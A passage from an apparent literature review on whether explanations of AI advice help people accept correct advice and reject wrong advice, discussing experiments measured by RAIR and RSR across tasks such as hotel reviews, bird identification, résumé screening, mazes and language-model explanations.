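Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used the same type of hotel reviews and a similar interface, and again had the AI give wrong advice half the time. Their 302 participants each judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three pay schemes. The basic scheme paid 50 cents for a right answer, another also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one, and the third paid the 50 cents only if the person answered within 30 seconds. About a third of the participants saw only the advice, a third also saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third also saw reasons written by ChatGPT.

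Under the basic scheme, highlighted words lowered RAIR, the opposite of what Schemmer and colleagues found. Haduong and Smith suggest that people trusted the advice less because some of the highlighting made no sense. For example, it marked the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine. If they are right, a nonsensical explanation can make people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

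*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* also found no sign that highlighting makes people accept more right advice. In the experiment, 274 people identified the species of birds in 12 photographs, and the AI was right about seven of them. People who saw highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI had a RAIR of 33.1%, compared with 41.1% for people who saw no explanation. Their RSR was also lower, at 83.7% compared with 88.8%. Neither difference was significant.

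#### Screening job applicants

The best evidence on how highlighting affects the rejection of wrong advice comes from a personnel-selection task. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reported five experiments with 1,403 participants, three of which tested explanations. Students played a recruiter and decided whether each of 16 applicants was suitable for a job as head of quality management at a car company. The researchers wrote the two-page résumés so that exactly half the applicants met the criteria.

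An AI system called "AI-Hire" gave correct advice on 75% of the résumés. The researchers chose at random which résumés came with wrong advice, so that it wasn't concentrated on difficult cases. In one experiment, the explanation coloured the words on the résumé that mattered most to the AI, and participants had 60 seconds per résumé. Another experiment had no time limit because some people had found the colouring overwhelming. The third replaced the colouring with a bar for each criterion, which was green if the applicant fully met it and red if not.

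People who received wrong advice made the right decision 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% for people who had no AI. Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the three experiments, and their effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

These results are more informative than most null results because 517 people saw advice in the three experiments, and each received wrong advice on about four résumés. There were only two possible answers, so a right decision after wrong advice means the person rejected it. Explanations multiplied the odds of rejecting wrong advice by 1.26 in the first experiment, 0.75 in the second and 1.07 in the third. The combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise results, is 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.88 to 1.30. If people reject 62% of wrong advice without explanations,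 that interval corresponds to rejecting between 59% and 68% with them. Explanations are therefore unlikely to increase overreliance by a large amount on this task.

This doesn't mean that people used the explanations to judge the advice, because the explanations seem not to have been persuasive. They had little effect on how often people followed right advice either. But after wrong advice, people who had seen the bar charts were 0.34 points more confident in their decision on a seven-point scale (p = .008), although they were no more likely to be right.

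### Similar examples

The bird experiment supports the argument most clearly, but only for explanations that contained examples. Some participants saw two photographs from the AI's training data that it treated as most similar to the bird they were shown. Others saw these photographs with the influential parts highlighted.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR − 1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
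| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.30 | +7.2 points |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.17 | +4.1 points |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.28 | +7.3 points |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.23 | +5.5 points |

People who saw examples, with or without highlighting, gave up right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. Their RSR was 12.8 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6). Their RAIR was 8.6 points higher, but the paper doesn't report that difference as significant. RAIR was significantly higher with examples than with highlighting alone. The fall in RSR is therefore better established than the rise in RAIR.

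A similar photograph might mislead people. If the AI mistakes a crow for a raven and shows two ravens that look much like the bird in the picture, the person sees good evidence that the AI's answer is plausible but has no photographs of crows to compare.

A second part of the experiment tested whether people understood the AI well enough to predict its answers from the explanations alone. When the AI was wrong and the examples were good, people who saw the examples guessed its answer 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighting. But in the main task, examples made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes, so being able to predict an AI's answer evidently doesn't mean people can tell whether it is right.

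The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from only five AI mistakes, which were the same for every participant. Someone whose first answers were right 60% of the time would have had about three chances to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers also did not specify their comparisons in advance. The study needs to be repeated with more birds.

### Written reasons

Written reasons should be the strongest test of the argument, since a language model can produce a fluent case for almost any answer. Haduong and Smith took this to an extreme by asking ChatGPT to explain advice it had not given. It explained why a review had received a particular label, and it could have done the same for the opposite label. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a review was deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides.

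Reasons like these contain no information about how the classifier reached its answer, and if the argument is right, they should raise RAIR and lower RSR. They raised both under the basic pay scheme. Across all three schemes, people who saw written reasons were significantly more accurate than people who saw no explanation (p < .001). As in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was right only half the time, so switching more often would not have produced this gain. The reasons for right answers may have been more convincing than those for wrong ones.

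The benefit did not persist when participants had to answer within 30 seconds, and both ratios fell significantly in the group with written reasons. In Haduong and Smith's overall statistical model, which covers both types of explanation and all the pay schemes, explanations are associated with lower RSR and no clear change in RAIR. Each participant had only about two chances to keep a right answer under each scheme, so the effect of written reasons on RSR is uncertain.

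#### Puzzles and law questions

Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* show how much the result can depend on the task. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles. They chose an answer, could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a different model.

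The explanation increased people's confidence but not their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the AI's answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation (p = .010).

In 206 of the paper's trials, the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The AI was right in 108 of these. Participants had the right answer in 70 of those 108 after seeing the AI's answer and in 67 after seeing the explanation, so RAIR fell from 65% to 62%. In the other 98 trials, where the AI was wrong, participants had the right answer in 33 both before and after the explanation.

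The experiment was a poor test of whether explanations persuade people, so these figures are only weak evidence against it. As in the ECG study, the people who were easiest to persuade had already switched when they saw the answer without an explanation. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 27 participants. The confidence interval for the difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice includes large differences in either direction.

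In the second experiment, 100 other students solved ten puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's advice from the start. The AI gave the right answer to six of the puzzles. When it was wrong, people with written explanations chose the right answer only 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the four groups. But each group had only 20 people, and the differences between the groups were not significant (p = .055).

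The third experiment gives the best evidence against the argument. Eighty students, 20 in each group, answered ten law school admission questions with advice that was right on six of them.

| Information shown | Followed right advice | Found the right answer despite wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With reasons from a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
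| With reasons from experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw reasons from ChatGPT-5, which also gave the advice, did much better both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. Greater persuasiveness can't explain this, because it should have made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong advice.

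This experiment found a large improvement with right advice, but the improvement with wrong advice is less certain. It is a difference between 22 and 38 of 80 decisions, which would give a p-value of about .009 if all those decisions were independent, but about .06 if decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.3. The paper reports a highly significant difference between the four groups, but it gives exactly the same test statistic for this measure as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. There were also only four questions with wrong advice, and the flaws in the AI's reasoning on those four may have been unusually easy to see.

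The expert reasons came from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. In this experiment, people who read expert reasons did slightly better with wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison group in the earlier study had also seen the AI's confidence. Still, the result shows that the same kind of explanation need not have the same effect in a different experiment.

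#### Used cars

In the largest of the 2026 experiments, explanations appeared to increase acceptance of the advice, with no clear change in judgement. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and half of the 240 participants also saw reasons it had written.

People followed 74.6% of correct advice when it came with explanations and 69.9% when it did not (p = .007). They rejected slightly less of the wrong advice when it came with explanations (37.7% compared with 40.0%), but this difference was not significant. Explanations improved overall accuracy, as the researchers had predicted (one-sided p = .025).

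The data don't establish that the reasons helped people accept right advice without making them more overreliant. The reasons multiplied the odds of following right advice by 1.26. If they had done the same for wrong advice, the rejection rate would have fallen to 34.6%, which is well within the range that the data allow. The researchers tested whether the effect on following advice differed between right and wrong advice, and found no significant difference (p = .387). They rightly warn against reading their result as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Following more of the advice improved accuracy anyway, because most of it was right.

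Another part of the same experiment fits the argument more closely. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow right advice more often (74.7% versus 69.8%, p = .004) and reject wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%, p = .040).

The change came from cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. For those cars, people who saw the verdicts followed 80.0% of right advice instead of 70.8%, and rejected 25.0% of wrong advice instead of 37.5%. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. People seem to have treated two verdicts from the same model as independent confirmation.

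### Meta-analyses of explanation effects

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improves people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction doesn't improve it further. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. This second finding is about AI assistance in general, so it is little evidence about explanations.

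Neither result can show whether explanations increase overreliance, because both concern overall performance. If explanations make people accept more right advice and more wrong advice, the gains and losses can cancel out, as they roughly did in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. An average effect of zero could therefore mean that explanations changed nothing or that they changed behaviour a great deal. A meta-analysis could distinguish these possibilities by pooling results for right and wrong advice separately. It would also have to separate the types of explanation. If highlighting makes people accept less advice and examples make them accept more, pooling the two could again give an average near zero.

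### Which claim survives

Explanations can change how people respond to advice. Similar photographs of birds, written reasons about used cars and written reasons for law questions all did, although no effect appeared in the résumé experiments.

The claim that explanations generally increase overreliance is also too strong. Its best support comes from a bird-photograph task and from the beer-review and law-question tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study, all of which included only a handful of AI mistakes. The résumé experiments make a large increase unlikely for that task. In the 2026 law-question experiment, people handled wrong advice better when they saw the reasons for it. The small studies that found no significant fall in RSR are weak evidence either way. Earlier experiments on income prediction and logic questions also found no significant effect of explanations, but had too little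 data to rule out a moderate one.

The evidence better supports the claim that explanations increase acceptance of AI advice, though the effect depends on the type of explanation. Similar examples and written reasons usually made people accept more correct advice, while highlighting did so in one experiment with RAIR but not in two others. Where acceptance rose, discrimination also improved in a few experiments, but none of these has been successfully replicated. Adding explanations to AI advice may therefore lead people to follow more of it, but designers should not assume that people will also catch more of its mistakes.

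## Making explanations that help people reject wrong advice

Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI have had mixed results. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention such as an explanation made reliance more appropriate, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six reported no explicit effect. The main reply to the argument that explanations increase overreliance is that most explanations tested so far did not make the advice easy to check, and that people will catch more mistakes with explanations that do.

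### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues make this case with a cost-benefit account. Like Holstein and colleagues, they treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh accuracy against effort. But in their account, people can check the AI's answer as well as accept it or solve the problem alone.

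Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who solves the problem or checks the advice properly will be right 95% of the time, so the extra accuracy is worth 0.9 pence on average. If solving and checking each take effort worth 1.5 pence, the person will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort of checking to 0.5 pence makes checking worthwhile. But if the problem is so easy that solving it takes only 0.5 pence of effort, the explanation makes no difference because the person would solve it anyway. Doubling the reward makes the extra accuracy worth 1.8 pence, enough for people to check even without an explanation.

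On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an argument about a passage is roughly as much work as answering the question about the passage.

### Highlighted routes through mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account using mazes with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route would find the mistake.

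Participants saw the advice from the start, so the researchers measured the share of wrong advice that people accepted, not relative self-reliance (RSR). The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice, converted from the paper's estimates. A value of 1 means the odds stayed the same.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | easy | 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
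| Highlighted route instead of answer only | medium | 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only | hard | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| The same comparison, in a later experiment with bonuses | hard | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | hard | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | hard | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

The effect on hard mazes is large. If people who saw only the answer accepted 60% of wrong advice, multiplying the odds by 0.18 would reduce that to about 21%. Written directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same information as the highlighted route but were harder to follow, and they neither reduced nor increased overreliance. The lack of an increase is evidence against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence.

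In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any wrong advice, but they had only about 45 opportunities to do so in total, and the true rate could still be several per cent.

A final experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits working with the AI's answer alone, or earn fewer and also see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So, as the account predicts, people gave up more credits for the explanations that saved them more effort.

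The evidence that the effect depends on difficulty is weaker. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include a large reduction in overreliance. Different people did the easy and hard mazes, and the paper reports no test of whether explanations had a larger effect on the hard ones.

The researchers also did not report how often people rejected right advice, so we can't calculate discrimination directly. But on hard mazes, people who saw the route were more accurate overall. Since four-fifths of the advice was right, simply being more suspicious of all advice would be unlikely to produce that gain. The gain is good evidence of better discrimination, though under ideal conditions, because the route crossed a wall when the AI was wrong and never when it was right. Explanations from real AI systems are not guaranteed to differ so clearly between right and wrong advice.

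The team had first tried to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages, using one paragraph for the easy condition and five for the hard one, with explanations that highlighted the answer in the text. The effects did not appear to be large, so the researchers stopped both studies early and did not report the results. They suggest that even five paragraphs were easy to skim, and some participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. This fits the account, but almost any null result would fit if researchers can decide afterwards that the task was too easy. A stronger test would measure beforehand how much effort each task takes to solve and to check, then predict the size of the effect for each one.

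### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but whose proposed solutions are quick to check. For example, if an explanation highlights a route through a maze, a person can confirm that the maze has a way through by tracing that route.

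Highlighted words in a hotel review don't work like this, because nothing on the screen can settle whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

Highlighting can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm answers the question. But if a film review praises the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, an AI could highlight the praise and wrongly classify the review as positive. The praise would be a plausible reason for that answer, and the reader would have to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake.

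An explanation that exposes bad reasoning doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, for example, could still be right about a particular animal. A person who sees the bad reasoning might therefore reject a right answer, and if the answer is wrong, they still have to work out the right one themselves. Explanations that only reveal bad reasoning could therefore raise RSR while lowering relative AI reliance (RAIR).

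Some explanations can also let a person confirm that advice is right without letting them show that it is wrong. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is a way through, but there may still be one. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them gives little information about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to all three would help, though the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

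They also expect an explanation to help if it makes the answer easier to check, even if it doesn't settle the question. An example is a highlighted route that stops 90% of the way to the exit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment that fits this prediction. Partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of these tasks, and in all five, people with AI help outperformed both the AI and people alone. People with AI help did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

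The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves, after the results were published. They also used complementary performance as the outcome, which doesn't show whether people rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice. And people can't verify an AI system's advice on many decisions. A judge, for example, can't check whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

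Fok and Weld also object to measures, such as RSR, that judge reliance by its outcome. Someone who consults the best doctor in the world and has a bad outcome through bad luck has not relied on the doctor inappropriately. This objection is weaker when people can verify the advice, because they can then find out that it is wrong before they follow it.

### Making people think first

An explanation that is easy to check doesn't help people who never look at it. Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick, automatic decisions so that people think before they accept advice. These designs come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

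Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs and analysed data from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI was correct for 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for four possible replacements.

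The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see the advice and explanation.
- **Update:** participants answered first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants waited 30 seconds for the advice and explanation to appear.

Other participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases along with the AI's confidence, and some worked without AI. The table shows results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how accurate participants were when the advice was right, but this can be estimated from their other figures because a quarter of the advice was wrong.

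| Result for the first choice | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so anyone who compared its list with the photograph could have noticed that an ingredient was missing. Yet when people saw the explanation immediately, only 8% chose the correct ingredient in these cases. The forcing designs raised that to 27%, still well below the 49% for people working without AI.

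The forcing designs significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed on the first choice (p = .003). For the full decision, which also required the best replacement, that share fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. With forcing, people more often found the best answer despite wrong advice (9% compared with 3%). Overall accuracy was similar with and without forcing, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other.

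#### Did underreliance rise?

Underreliance probably rose a little. By the estimates in the table, forcing lowered accuracy when the advice was right from 72% to 67% on the first choice, and the same calculation gives a fall from about 46% to 41% on the full decision. Neither change has a significance test. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing functions reduce reliance on right advice.

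A rough way to check whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong is to work out what would have happened if they had ignored a random quarter of the advice and given their own answers instead. If their own answers never matched the AI's wrong ones, they would have followed 48% of wrong advice on the first choice, the same as the observed rate. Their accuracy would have been about 64% when the AI was right and 18% when it was wrong. The actual figures were 67% and 27%, so forcing may have improved people's judgement as well as making them follow less advice. The "update" design recorded first answers, but the paper does not report RAIR or RSR for it.

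The experiment also can't show whether people needed the explanations, because everyone who had AI help saw one. Stopping to think might have worked just as well if people had seen only the AI's answer. In Yan's study, answering before seeing the AI's advice made student teachers much less likely to copy it when it was wrong.

#### User ratings and who benefited

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than explanations shown immediately (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off, because people handled wrong advice worst with the designs they trusted and liked most. But people who trust advice tend to follow more of it, so this correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective.

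The researchers also checked whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking, by splitting participants at the median score. On the full decision, accuracy with wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helped people who already enjoy thinking hard.

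That conclusion is uncertain. On the first choice, the two halves improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. People with higher scores trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

*AI Watchdog* cites a later, less encouraging experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

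#### Second opinions

Showing people a second opinion is another way to make them question advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. In two experiments with 944 participants in total, always showing a second opinion reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the researchers attributed the opinion to another person or another AI. People followed the AI's advice less often, but there was no sign that they had become better at choosing which advice to reject, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

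In a third experiment, with 336 participants, some people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted wrong advice less often than similar people who had no second opinions, and they didn't reject right advice more often. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. As with explanations on request, the people who ask may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

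### When the explanation is wrong

In the maze experiments, the explanation was faulty exactly when the advice was wrong. In practice, an AI can give a bad explanation for right advice or a convincing one for wrong advice. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) varied the correctness of the advice and the explanation independently in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with advice. Each person saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong advice with a correct or incorrect explanation.

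About half the participants saw a written description of the bird. The others saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that were most similar to the photograph they were judging. The researchers counted a description as correct if it matched the species the AI had named. They counted the photographs as correct if all three showed that species, and as incorrect if at least two showed something else. So if the AI mistook one warbler for another, three photographs of the species it had wrongly named counted as a correct explanation.

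Photographs that matched the AI's answer were persuasive whether or not the answer was right. When the AI was wrong, experts who had first given the right answer kept it 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they didn't. When the AI was right, matching photographs raised RAIR by 16 percentage points for experts (p = .10) and by 26 points for non-experts (p = .01).

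For experts, matching photographs increased RAIR by 0.16 and reduced RSR by 0.28, so the sum of the two fell by 0.12. The photographs mostly made experts more willing to switch to the AI's advice, with no sign that they helped experts tell right advice from wrong. Mismatched photographs made experts more likely to reject the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Mismatched photographs couldn't help people tell whether the advice was right in this experiment, because the researchers showed them equally often with right and wrong advice. In ordinary use, mismatches might be more common when the AI is wrong, and then it would be sensible to treat them as a warning. Designers can check this by comparing how often their system's explanations are inconsistent when its answers are right and when they are wrong.

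Written descriptions had less effect. Experts' RSR was 9 points higher with correct descriptions than with incorrect ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .41). Non-experts' RAIR differed by only 3 points (p = .68). Whether the wording sounded certain ("definitely") or uncertain ("might be") made no significant difference with either kind of explanation.

The researchers sorted real explanations into correct and incorrect ones, so the two kinds came with different birds. Some of the difference in RSR could come from the birds rather than the explanations, since experts will be more reluctant to give up an answer they find obvious.

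The results also provide almost no evidence of how well non-experts resist wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by 35 to 40 percentage points to between 43% and 46%, so they were right only about 7% of the time alone. Together, the 53 non-experts gave about 46 right first answers, and only those followed by wrong advice count towards RSR. Morrison and colleagues report no significant difference in non-experts' RSR between correct and incorrect explanations, but a difference would be very hard to detect with so few cases.

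Wrong explanations may also do harm that neither ratio measures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with help from an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they had the AI's help and when they later worked alone. To detect the later harm, an experimenter has to end the study with questions that people answer without AI.

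## Measuring reliance on language models that explain themselves

Researchers designed most of the measures described so far for an AI that gives one answer to one question. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually gives its answer and reasons together in one fluent text, which can contain many claims. People often ask it because they have no answer of their own, and some of their questions have no single correct answer.

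Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot whether they can visit a museum on Monday afternoon. The chatbot says yes, and adds that the museum opens on Mondays, closes at 6 pm, charges £12 and is ten minutes' walk from the station. All of this is true except the price, which is £18. Because the answer is right, a tourist who follows it shows no overreliance by the usual measures, even if they believe the wrong price and arrive without enough money.

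### Reasons that arrive with the answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects how the model reached its answer (faithfulness), whether it makes sense to people (plausibility) and whether it helps them achieve their goal (utility). A language model's reasons can be plausible without being faithful. Reliance experiments test only utility, which requires a version of the reply without the reasons.

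In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people in the US eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. To create the replies, the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. They then cut the reasoning from some replies and added three source links to others. Half the answers each person saw were wrong.

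| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Estimated RAIR | Estimated RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Participants answered only once, with the reply on the screen, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are rough estimates. The estimates assume that people accepted a bare answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, because they had no way to judge it. Under this assumption, people would have been right about 40% of the time on their own and would have accepted the bare answer in 45% of disagreements. The 40% is plausible because the researchers kept only questions on which people in a pilot study did worse than chance. The other rows use the same 40%, following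 the control-group method in *Beyond AI advice*.

The estimates help explain why people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones in the first row. Many people probably already believed the wrong answer.

Explanations increased agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% (p = .002) and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The second increase could be chance on its own, but when people also had sources, explanations increased agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that these explanations increased overreliance.

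Sources were more useful, because they made people agree with more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .002). But the links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, which a real chatbot can't guarantee, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

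Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002). This is encouraging, but it rests on three questions that may have differed from the rest in other ways. People might also have rejected right answers with contradictory explanations, but there were none to test this. Contradictory explanations were not clearly better than none, since people who saw no explanation agreed with 73.2% of wrong answers.

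#### An earlier warning from fact-checking

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar danger with GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, which other people had written to be hard to verify. Accuracy was 59% without help and 74% with the model's verdict and explanation. Reading passages from Wikipedia worked about as well (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

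But when the explanation supported the wrong verdict, accuracy was 35%, compared with 49% for people without help. Each group had only 16 people, and no group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations.

With the unaided group as a baseline, the estimated RAIR is 0.67 and the estimated RSR is 0.71. People sometimes reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, most often because the explanation contradicted itself. That clue will be less useful if newer models contradict themselves less often.

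Si and colleagues also showed some people two arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. Because a reply that argues both sides gives people no recommendation to agree with or switch to, the agreement fraction, the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR are undefined, and researchers have to use accuracy instead.

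#### Explanations next to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims and could open the two documents the AI had used to reach its verdict. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
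|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence lets people assess AI output more critically. But all participants had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that explanations would have caused more overreliance without that evidence.

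The response options also affect what the figures mean. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so someone who rejected a correct prediction had not given a wrong answer. Rejecting 27% of correct predictions therefore represents lost time, which is different from the underreliance that RAIR measures.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, the AI gave reasons for its advice only when the user's trust was low. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses. The AI's answers were simulated, but GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

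Because there were first answers, the usual ratios work. Underreliance was 1 − RAIR and, with two options, overreliance was 1 − RSR.

When trust was 4 or lower, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. The sum of underreliance and overreliance also fell, by 9% to 38%, so any rise in overreliance was smaller than the drop in underreliance. When trust was above 8, explanations of why the AI's advice might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Giving either kind of explanation every time helped less, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

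The researchers then tested both kinds together on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. At low trust, underreliance was 44.4% with the adaptive explanations and 65.1% without them. At high trust, overreliance was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without. Across all the moments of low or high trust, the two rates summed to 68.2% with the adaptive explanations and 83.5% without. For questions with two options, that sum is 1 minus discrimination (RAIR + RSR − 1), so discrimination was about 0.32 with them and 0.17 without. The adaptive explanations seem to have helped people judge the advice better, rather than only changing how often they followed it.

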